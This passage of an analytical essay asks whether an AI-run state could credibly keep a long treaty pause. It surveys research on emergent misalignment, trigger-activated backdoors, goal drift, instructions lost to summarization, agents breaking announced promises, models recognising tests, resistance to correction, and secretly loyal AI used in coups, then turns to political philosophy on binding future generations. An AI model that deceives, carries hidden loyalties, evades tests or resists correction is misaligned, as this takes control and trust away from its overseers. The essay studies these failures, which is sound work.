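Treaty-following AI would therefore protect the pause best against a government that wanted to cheat while staying in the agreement. It would do much less if the government were prepared to leave openly, in which case A would gain mainly time and a warning.

### AI as a guarantor between rivals

A and B could instead give the dangerous capability to a system that neither controls. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising state threatens to overtake a dominant one. Like Powell, the post traces such wars to commitment problems. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. States have occasionally created a similar authority over themselves, as the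 American states did when they gave a federal government control of armed force. Rival great powers have never had an institution they all trusted with that much force.

An AI that controlled weapons and followed fixed rules indefinitely might be such an institution. This would only work if AI systems could construct the deal and humans trusted them. The author suggests that the two sides' systems could inspect each other's weights, train a new system together or hold its weights in joint custody. Leaders might trust the result because they would already rely on AI to run their armies and economies.

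The states would not have to trust the AI completely, because the deal only has to be better than the alternative. Using the earlier figures for war and domination, a state could accept a shared AI with up to a 20% chance of siding with its rival. Elections in B would then matter much less to A, because B's government would no longer control the means of dominating A.

The author points out that inspecting a model's weights does not show how it will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage a system both had trained, and that every method of checking needs to be checked itself. The author guesses that sufficiently powerful AI could overcome these problems, but is unsure, and adds that the work might take so long that one state gains a decisive advantage first.

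AI could also make the underlying problem worse, because faster technological change makes it harder for states to trust promises about the future. The post predicts that the higher stakes will push states to negotiate, but one reader replied that uncertainty about who would win might become intolerable and lead to war. The argument holds only if AI improves cooperation faster than it increases the fear of losing, and the post does not show that it would.

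The long reflection adds another difficulty, because an AI with a permanent monopoly on force would be the kind of world authority that the parties meant to put off creating. The author expects small agreements to grow into larger ones and become permanent. A and B could try to stop early by giving the AI control of only the forbidden technology, but they would keep their other weapons, and one of them might use these to seize the technology.

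### Stability is not restraint

A state can be as stable in pursuing conquest as in keeping the peace. The methods described in *AGI and Lock-in* would preserve a wide variety of values. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

Turnover sometimes removes a hostile government, and a state locked against turnover would lose that chance of improvement. Shulman attributes the Soviet collapse to Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of a system he thought terrible in many ways and would not use violence to hold it together. A ruling party with advanced AI might rate its officials on a loyalty index and use AI to raise their scores, which would make it much harder for someone like Gorbachev to reach the top.

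Shulman fears that such methods could also make a regime more extreme. Iran's ruling clerics might notice that some AI systems weaken their users' faith while others strengthen it. If they adopted the ones that strengthen faith and used them themselves, each generation of leaders could be more fervent than the last. A partner might then face a government more secure and more hostile than the one it had signed with.

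Locking in values also changes how A's risk builds up over time. If A cannot inspect B's governing AI, it might estimate a 10% chance that the builders gave the AI hostile aims. If a hostile system would break the pause and a restrained one never would, A's risk is at most 10%, however long the pause lasts. With a human government that starts out restrained and has a 2% chance each year of turning hostile, the risk passes 10% in the sixth year and keeps rising. If A tolerates a risk of up to 20%, it would accept the human-run partner for 11 years and the AI-run partner indefinitely. But if A put the chance of hostile aims at 30%, and the AI could act on them at once, A would refuse the AI-run partner even for one year.

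A state's aims can also be mistaken without being hostile. A state that had locked in Kant's moral views in the 1790s might have been a peaceful neighbour, but it would still be enforcing his opinions about women and race today.

Defenders of the idea can reply that B could lock in only the promise, rather than a complete set of values, and leave everything else to its voters. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But if those sources can change the promise, A still depends on B's politics. Otherwise, people who conclude after long thought that the pause should end will have no way to end it.

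A and B could agree that the ban ends only when both consent. Neither could withdraw on its own, but together they could end the ban if both came to see it as a mistake. A single partner could still keep the ban in place permanently by refusing consent, which is a serious drawback in an agreement with many members.

A gains from B's stability only if it can check what B has locked in. It would want to test B's system in simulated crises, including some that seemed to offer a chance to dominate A, and to examine the system's reasoning. B has reason to refuse, because the same access could reveal military secrets. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that this conflict between openness and security has hurt the prospects of past arms control agreements. They point to secure facilities where companies already let foreign governments inspect source code while protecting it from theft. B could offer something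 similar, but A would also need proof that the system it inspected was the one in charge.

A also needs a say in the system's design, because if A can only inspect it after B has finished, A might only confirm that its aims are hostile. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, and give those systems the power to enforce it. A could then insist that the system protect the pause itself, rather than some broader goal that might later favour breaking it.

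If each state designed its system alone, the systems' aims might conflict. A reader of Forethought's article asked whether such institutions might fight until one wiped out the others. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, even rational agents with incompatible goals would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight, unless one of them valued the other's losses for their own sake. Two locked states might therefore keep the peace, but neither could hope that the other would elect a friendlier government. A would have to negotiate before B completed its system, while B's leaders could still change the system's aims.

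## How an AI-run state could still break its word

Suppose B has handed its main decisions to a governing AI built to keep the fifty-year pause, and A examined the system before signing. An election can no longer end the promise, but the system that governs B can still change. B may replace it with a more capable model in year six, or engineers may retrain it to fix an unrelated fault. A few officials may seize control of it. Its behaviour may also change without anyone modifying it, as it accumulates experience or faces a case that the treaty's drafters never considered.

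Researchers have tested current language models for several of these failures. They used games and short simulations, so their results can show that a failure is possible and sometimes what causes it, but not how often it would happen in a system a state built to govern.

### When one model replaces another

AI systems already help engineers build later AI systems, and some researchers expect them to do more of this work. A guarantee about B's present system gives little assurance if that system will help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest discuss this problem under "succession" and describe a possible remedy, in which system n would refuse to help build system n+1 unless n+1 carried the same restraint. If every system followed this rule, all later systems would carry the restraint built into the first.

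Patell and Guest expect it to be extremely hard to preserve restraint from one AI system to the next, because developers can't yet make even one system refuse reliably. Small failure rates also add up. If each replacement has a 99.9% chance of preserving the restraint, the total risk of losing it stays below 20% for 223 replacements. With a new model every year, a fifty-year pause would stay well within that limit, but over a thousand years the risk would reach 63%.

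Nobody has measured how likely a governing AI is to break its word, but successive models from one company can behave very differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Size probably explains part of the OpenAI decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The study didn't test whether developers could keep the rate constant if they tried. Still, a government that upgraded its system only for better performance might unintentionally change how it treats its partners.

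Some older theoretical work concerns whether an agent could ever have good grounds to trust a more capable successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. "Tiling" means that each agent approves a successor much like itself, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

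B would install a more capable system because the old one couldn't work out everything the new one would do, so the old system couldn't check its successor's actions one by one. It would need a general argument that the successor acts only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore respect the pause. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of proof, if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, cannot establish in general that whatever it proves is true. The old system therefore can't vouch in this way for a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It can vouch for one with weaker rules, but that successor could approve only a system with still weaker rules, so reasoning power would decline with each replacement.

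Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. They did not settle how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors, and a real governing AI would almost certainly reason that way. B's engineers could rely on strong evidence instead of proof, but each replacement would then carry a small chance of failure.

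The rule for successors also conflicts with keeping AI systems "corrigible", which means that they let people correct them, retrain them or switch them off. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers think preventing accidents with powerful AI systems requires the ability to modify their goals, and the rule would deliberately suppress that ability.

Suppose that in year eight, B's engineers discover that the governing AI reads "use" of the forbidden technology so broadly that it blocks cancer research. They ask the AI to help retrain its successor. A hostile government trying to loosen the pause might make the same request and give the same reason.

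The system could decline to help with its own retraining but let engineers do it themselves. People could still correct the system, and the promise would last until B found engineers willing to end it. As AI takes over more of building AI, fewer people will be able to do this work without its help. A refusal to help would then protect the pause better, but it would also make it harder for B to repair its own government. A system that resisted retraining would protect the pause even better, but nobody could fix it if its builders had made a mistake.

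As a compromise, the treaty could require A's consent for any retraining that affects the restraint and let B carry out other retraining without it. This works only if engineers can tell which retraining affects the restraint.

### What a little retraining can change

An AI-run state might not keep its promises longer, because training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a contract killing to a user who was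 tired of her husband.

The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. These figures depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the first model's rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

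Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same flawed code, but with the user openly asking for it, for instance to teach a class. These models did not show the broad harmful behaviour to a similar degree. The researchers suspect that the intention implied by the training examples matters more than the content. If so, B could teach its system to attack computer networks for a lawful exercise with little effect on its other behaviour. Much the same material, presented differently, could change how the system behaves in general.

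A partner could easily miss such a change if it relied on one overall safety score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets that cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad answers could differ greatly in the kinds they gave. When the team trained models on the same questions with good answers, bad behaviour hardly increased, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change. However, the team fine-tuned each model only once on each data set, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

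Engineers may learn to prevent this. The "persona subspace" in the other paper's title is a pattern of internal activity present in a model before fine-tuning. Suppressing it throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that a model passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a certain cue appeared. Betley and colleagues deliberately produced such models, which gave harmful answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

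Giving vicious advice is quite different from planning to break a treaty. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so a governing AI altered in this way would be more likely to act erratically than to pursue conquest. It could still deploy a forbidden technology. A also could not safely let B decide alone which retraining was unrelated to the pause.

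### Drift while the model stays the same

A governing AI would work at one task for years, and its conduct could change without any retraining. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit, and exposed it to emails and news stories that pressured it toward a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. No message contained a direct order to change goals.

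All four models drifted from their goal to some degree. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift), models told simply to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to ignore every other aim reduced the drift considerably. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

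Newer models resist this pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation with more explicit instructions. Over 30 rounds of trading, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted more than slightly. The team then had the other models take over the fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, moved further away from it. Only GPT-5.1 kept to the goal consistently across versions of the experiment. In a second simulation, in which models ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room, most recovered from the bad record, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

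B could run into the same problem when it replaced its governing AI. It might install a sound new system but give it the files of a predecessor that had spent ten years stretching the treaty's terms. The new system might treat those files as precedent, as a new official would. B could withhold the files, but it would lose whatever the old system had learned about running the country.

Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A would welcome that inertia if a hostile government had rewritten the instructions, but it would block an honest correction just as effectively. Menon and colleagues similarly note that agents more resistant to drift may also be harder to correct.

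An AI agent can lose an instruction altogether. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so an agent that works for a long time periodically replaces the older part of its record with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents based on seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. They never did so while the full rule was in the record, but after a summary they broke it in 30% of cases. They still obeyed the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. Putting the rule back after every summary eliminated the violations.

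Chen found that models kept following norms they had absorbed in training, such as not disclosing personal data, far better than arbitrary company policies. Summaries raised violations of the norms by 6 percentage points and violations of the policies by 50. Most treaty clauses would be closer to company policies, since ordinary morality gives no reason to ban a particular laboratory trial until year fifty. B could train the clause into its system or keep restoring it to the record. If B did neither, A might not notice that the system had stopped following the clause, because Chen's agents broke the rules without any change to their weights.

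The clause can also fail while it is still in the record. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from an agent's later contexts, from "binding drift", in which the goal is present but no longer connected to the thing it concerns. B's governing AI might keep the rule against using the forbidden technology but not apply it when a laboratory describes that use as a "defensive trial".

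Incomplete wording can have the same effect. In the investment simulation, GPT-5-mini strayed from the goal until the instructions stated that its budget included shares it already held. In another version, even with explicit wording, several models spent new money correctly but kept old shares they should have sold. A governing AI that made a similar mistake might start no new weapons programme but leave an existing one running.

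The drafters of a fifty-year treaty could close that gap, but they can't anticipate every invention. When an unforeseen one appeared, B's system would have to judge for itself how the treaty applied. The experiments provide little evidence of how well it would do this, because Menon and colleagues used choices between two goals in which the right answer was usually clear.

### Promises between AI agents

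If A asks B's system whether it still values the pause, the answer is weak evidence of how the system will act. In the investment simulation, models often wrote that they were following the assigned goal while making trades that departed from it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, compared words and actions more directly. They had groups of five AI agents play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. When all five agents used the same model, how often they broke their announcements varied widely from game to game.

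| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the highest rates, the agents had already written more than 90% of these breaches into their private plans. Some of the breaches did no harm. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often in that game, but they did so by ordering the expensive meal.

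With experience, some agents broke their word less often and others more often. In the restaurant game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. In a game where one player has to make a sacrifice for everyone, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10% of its announcements to breaking over 30% within a few rounds, perhaps because the other players had shown that they would volunteer. A governing AI might likewise become less reliable after finding that its partners were forgiving.

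When Shi and colleagues put different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as talk. The resulting gaps in the players' payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If A and B bought their systems from different developers, the systems could agree on a text but disagree about whether it was binding.

The same group had already studied one-off games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They assigned promises to nine models, which broke them in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models' written reasoning did not acknowledge the breach. The researchers had chosen the promises, so the models were not breaking commitments of their own.

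In both experiments, agents gave up nothing by making an announcement and faced no penalty for breaking it. A treaty with inspectors and a deposit would give an agent much stronger reasons to comply, and B could train its system specifically to honour agreements. Still, the experiments are evidence against assuming that an AI system keeps its word by default.

The last round of a repeated game is closer to what A fears most, because the other player can no longer retaliate, just as A could not once B was able to dominate it. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten, so its earlier behavior was a poor guide to its last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the last. Nothing real is at stake in a text game, however, and a system trained to govern might act differently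 in the last round.

### A change of rulers that needs few people

The failures described so far could happen even if everyone in charge of B's system meant to keep the pause. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. That dependence would end if AI systems could do their jobs and obeyed only one person. Someone plotting a coup would then need very few human allies, and could replace them with AI afterwards. Strikes and civil disobedience would also have less effect, because the new ruler could run the economy without the strikers. This would require AI far more capable than present systems, including robots that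 can fully replace human soldiers.

A coup of this kind could begin with an ordinary purchase. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that should follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict. The robots then sometimes follow the head of state's orders even when they are illegal. It could be equally unclear whether B's military systems should follow the treaty or the commander.

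The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on, until the army adopted a system that had it. Patell and Guest's rule for successors works in much the same way, but it passes on a restraint instead of a loyalty. Engineers who learned how to make a restraint survive many generations would therefore also learn a good deal about how to preserve a secret loyalty.

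Human commanders decide separately whether to join a plot, and using copies of one model removes that protection. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each independently has an even chance of refusing. All ten will join about once in a thousand attempts. If ten copies of the same model hold those posts, a plotter who secretly alters the model before B copies it would control all ten. The change could take effect as quickly as B could install an update.

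A would also lose one of its better warning signs, a change in the coalition supporting B's ruler. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce needs hardly any backers, so he could reverse B's policy while keeping the same coalition, and a rival could replace him without building one. B might also lack a group that, like Egypt's generals, had its own reasons for keeping the promise.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose B's forces use three models, each with a 2% chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter, who needs two of them. If these chances are independent, the plotter has about a 0.12% chance of getting at least two, compared with 2% if B relied on one model. But if one company's AI systems helped build all three, they might all share the same secret loyalty.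 Models from different suppliers might also interpret promises differently, as they did in the mixed groups.

Forethought also recommends rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, and independent audits to check the systems for secret loyalties. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to a coup. But some would be harder to remove, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider seizing power. A has its own interest in these safeguards, because whoever seized B's systems would also control the pause.

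### What a partner could see

Human governments mostly change in public. The table compares elections and coups with changes in a governing AI.

| Change in B | What A can see without B's help | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Election | The campaign, the result and the new ministers' statements | Millions of voters |
| Military coup | Troops in the capital and new rulers | Some of the army, while the rest stands aside |
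| New governing model | An announcement, if B makes one | A development team |
| Retraining of the same model | Possibly nothing | A few engineers, or one leader with obedient AI systems |
| Drift or a lost instruction | Changed decisions, perhaps years later | Nobody |

If turnover can be hidden, A has to worry that it has already happened, as well as that it might happen later. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone secretly turns B's system hostile, and that a hostile system would behave well until it was ready to dominate A. After ten quiet years, the chance that this has already happened is 18%, and B's good conduct doesn't lower it. If B had an elected government, A could at least see whether the ministers who supported the pause were still in office.

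B could reduce the uncertainty by giving A a digital fingerprint of the approved system, a short code calculated from its weights. If A could also confirm which system was running, a different code would show that someone had retrained it. But the code would also change after every harmless repair, and it wouldn't detect drift or lost instructions, which don't change the weights.

A could also test how the system behaves. If an altered system broke the pause in 1% of simulated crises, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. But a system that broke the pause only after receiving a secret phrase could pass any number of tests that did not include the phrase. A system might also behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that models had recognised they were being tested.

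The two states would need to agree on what counts as failure. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), military testing has no general criterion for goal drift or for whether an agent has kept its goal. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these are at an early stage and not standardised. Without an agreed measure, if a change alarmed A, B could describe it as a sensible adaptation to new circumstances.

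A can still test a copy of an AI system in many simulated wars, and so learn things it could never learn about a human minister. Although a hidden change might alter every running copy of the system at once, B could repair them all from one stored version if it found the change in time.

B could choose to make some changes public. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a "model specification", a document setting out how a developer intends an AI system to behave. If B published its specification, A could watch for amendments as it would watch for new laws. A would still need other evidence that the system behaved as described, since training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour.

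The treaty could also allow B to retrain its system only on announced dates, after both states had run the same tests on the old and new versions. That would give A some of the notice that an election provides. But B could not repair a dangerous security flaw overnight, so it would probably insist on an exception for emergencies. Anyone in B who wanted to change the system without A's knowledge would have a reason to declare an emergency.

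## Whether a government may bind those who come after it

Most of the safeguards that would reassure A also take power away from people in B, including B's own voters. Elections let citizens dismiss rulers who serve them badly and reverse what those rulers did. The same power makes B's fifty-year pause uncertain, because voters may elect a government to end it. If B bars any elected government from ending the pause, its citizens will live under a rule they can't change, and after enough years most of them will have had no part in making it.

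Under international law, a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties, but that settles only what the state owes its treaty partners. A citizen can accept the law and still ask what right her grandparents had to decide for her. The answer bears on her government's legitimacy, meaning its right to rule as distinct from its ability to rule.

### The earth belongs to the living

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, raised the question in a letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without using it up. Jefferson argued that if a man could borrow without limit against his land, he could spend its income for several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a whole people, so no generation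 had the right to take on more debt than it could repay in its own time.

Since people are born and die every day, Jefferson needed a date at which one generation gives way to the next. He chose the moment when a majority of the adults who made a decision have died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's tables of deaths, he worked out that half of all people aged 21 or over would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

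Jefferson expected the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that the power to repeal would be enough only if majorities could always get their way fairly. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, bribes corrupt them, and every proposal meets obstacles, so people can get rid of a law with an end date more easily than one they have to repeal.

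On Jefferson's theory, the pause would still bind B's new ministers in year ten, because most of the adults who accepted it would still be alive. He objected to rule by the dead, and a change of government alone would not raise that objection. But the pause would lapse in year 19. With today's longer lives, the same calculation would give a little over thirty years, still short of the pause's fifty. By the end of the pause, nobody in B under 68 would have been old enough to vote when it began.

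Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He feared that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government if a deadline passed without agreement. If property laws expired too, he argued, property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would fight over what should replace the old laws.

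Madison also thought the living could owe something to the dead. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and those who enjoy the improvements take on an obligation. A debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, who would also have suffered under the conqueror. His test was whether the burdens on the living exceed what their predecessors did for them.

A pause that saved B from domination would easily pass Madison's test. It also differs from Jefferson's example of debt, in which the generation of Louis XV borrows from Genoa, spends the money on food and drink, and leaves the interest to its successors. B's later citizens would get A's restraint in return every year, but they would go without whatever the banned technology could have given them. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, Madison's test would count against the pause.

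Madison argued that people born later must obey old laws because they tacitly assent to them, and he inferred this assent wherever nobody openly dissented. Thomas Paine took a position between the two in *Rights of Man* (1791). He denied that any parliament could bind posterity for ever and called governing "beyond the grave" a tyranny, but he also held that people consent to a law when they are free to repeal it and choose not to.

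Both arguments require that living citizens can act on their objections. If B's citizens could vote to end the pause and do not, their silence is some evidence that they accept it, but not if a governing AI would block repeal however they voted. A value-locked state, one built so that nobody inside it can change its basic goals, therefore cannot rely even on tacit assent, the most permissive of these theories.

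### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard model of self-binding, and many writers have applied it to constitutions. A people thinking clearly can use a constitution to bind itself against a panic or temptation it expects later. For B, the temptation might come in year thirty, when its laboratories are ahead of A's.

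Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent can be compatible with a constitution that pre-empts later consent. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Holmes's answer. A group cannot decide anything until it has settled on a way of deciding, and if the losers could reopen that question after every vote, no decision would stand. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore give later generations a power to decide that they would otherwise lack.

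Unlike a voting rule, however, the pause takes one decision away from voters. B's founders could reply that domination by A would end B's self-government, so the pause protects democracy as much as a voting rule does. That defence suits a ban on a weapon of conquest, but it is much weaker for a ban on settling other stars, because a democracy could settle them and remain a democracy.

In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes (2012) gives a different reason for self-binding that fits the pause better. A government that can commit itself to repaying loans borrows more cheaply. Similarly, if B could never bind its successors, A would have little reason to restrain itself in return, and those successors would lose the benefit of A's restraint.

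The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses, and Kis reports two of his objections. The first is that Ulysses is one man, who knows that the song will rob him of his judgement, while a people consists of many individuals who disagree in good faith. When a later majority rejects what an earlier one chose, the balance of opinion has changed without anyone losing their judgement, so there is no reason to treat the first majority's view as the people's real will and the second's as a lapse.

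In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the story because the Sirens' song is deadly. It would be harder in B in year thirty, when supporters of the pause would say that ambition had clouded the new majority's judgement, and the new majority would say that the founders had panicked over a danger that never came.

Elster came to think that constitution-makers often mean to bind their opponents rather than themselves, as B's original ministers may have done. Rothwell's recent thesis, *Ulysses Rebound*, replies that both sides of the debate wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. Even if Rothwell is right, people who had no say in a commitment need some other reason to accept it.

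Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* quotes an example from Spinoza, who admired the Persian kings because even they could not repeal an established law. In the Book of Daniel, Spinoza's source, jealous officials persuade King Darius to forbid prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days, and then report Daniel for praying to his God. The king wants to save Daniel but cannot revoke his own law, so he has him thrown to the lions, and Daniel survives only by a miracle. The rule against repealing laws protected Persians from a king's whims, but it also stopped Darius from correcting a mistake he recognised at once.

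Waldron also objects that judges who enforce a constitution are unlike Ulysses's crew. The crew had exact orders and so acted as his instruments, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles and so impose their own judgement on the people. Kis replies that elected representatives use their own judgement too, and that a majority of them may disagree with a majority of citizens, so the objection, if it succeeded, would condemn parliaments as well. He thinks a fully rational people may still bind itself to a procedure that is more likely to reach correct decisions, so long as the citizens, in Ronald Dworkin's phrase, "rule their officials, in the final analysis".

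A governing AI that has to decide whether a "defensive trial" is a "use" of the forbidden technology is closer to a judge than to one of the crew. B could limit the AI's discretion by consulting a fresh copy of the system from the day of signing, but the AI would then lose the ability to revise its reading in light of later practice. A copy of Madison from 1791, for example, would have overruled his decision as president in 1816 to sign a law creating a national bank. In 1791 he had argued that Congress had no power to create one, but by 1816 he thought that long acceptance by the public and every branch of government had settled the question.

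### How long constitutions have lasted

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. They lasted an average of 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. The conclusion of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the predicted life expectancy at 19 years, the same as the limit Jefferson proposed for laws. The match is a coincidence, because Jefferson wanted laws to lapse when most of their makers had died, whereas about half of the new constitutions in the 2007 study came into force within three years of a change of regime.

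The average also varies widely by region. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, found a mean of 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, and about 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Very old constitutions are rare everywhere. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached 100 years, although many of the others were enacted too recently to have done so.

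Constitutions that were easy to amend lasted much longer than those that were hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution with a fairly easy amendment procedure has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, against 13% for one with a fairly difficult procedure. Rulers who cannot lawfully change an inconvenient rule tend to discard the whole document. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years, and the country replaced it after three.

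This finding concerns whole constitutions, so it doesn't mean that B should make the pause easy to amend. Brazil, Argentina and Colombia all kept their constitutions in the 1990s and 2000s by changing the term limits that stood in their presidents' way, but A cares about whether one clause survives. Mexico is a better precedent. Its 1917 constitution limits presidents to one term, and no president has managed to evade the limit. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's enormous legitimacy among Mexicans.

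Even the more flexible group had a 30% chance of failing within fifty years, which is more than the 20% that A could accept in the earlier examples. But a treaty can outlive a constitution. Egypt adopted new constitutions in 2012 and 2014 and kept its peace treaty with Israel under both. B would therefore do well to put the pause in a treaty, even if its constitution also required the pause.

In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks what corresponds to Ulysses's ropes when a political community tries to bind itself. No outside power forces a government to obey its constitution. Elkins and colleagues think a constitution works by defining violations clearly enough for citizens and officials to recognise them and resist together. On that account, a rule in a human state lasts only while enough people are willing to defend it. An AI with the power to enforce the pause would not need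 their support. The pause would be harder to break, but B would also lose the process by which a rule that nearly everyone rejects eventually becomes unenforceable.

### What would give an AI the right to rule

People may owe obedience to a government because it governs well, because it decides by a fair procedure, or because they have agreed to it. An AI-run state's strongest claim to obedience would be the first. It might keep the peace, cure diseases and never take a bribe, which would answer several of Jefferson's complaints about assemblies.

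In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher examined where that argument leads. "Algocracy" is his word for rule by algorithms. If political questions have correct answers, and machines find them more reliably than people do, it may seem that machines should decide. David Estlund had already opposed a similar case for rule by experts, arguing that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone authority over others. Danaher thinks algorithms make the problem worse because people may be unable to follow their reasoning or take any real part in the decision. Refusing to use algorithms would mean giving up their benefits, and he doubts that better explanations, or even enhanced human minds, would let people keep up with them.

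A government's results also cannot settle a dispute about which results are good. Residents of a town that lost its factories to the pause and a family that fears war may agree on every fact about B's government but disagree about whether it governs well.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, holds that a good purpose justifies what power is used for, but not how it is used or who uses it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power are acting legitimately and have the authority to act. Rulers who rely on AI must therefore be able to explain its decisions to the community as a whole. Suppose B's governing AI closes a cancer laboratory for breaching the pause. Besides telling the director which rule she broke, the government would have to enable the public to check that the system had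 applied that rule and that somebody entitled to do so had given it the power to close laboratories.

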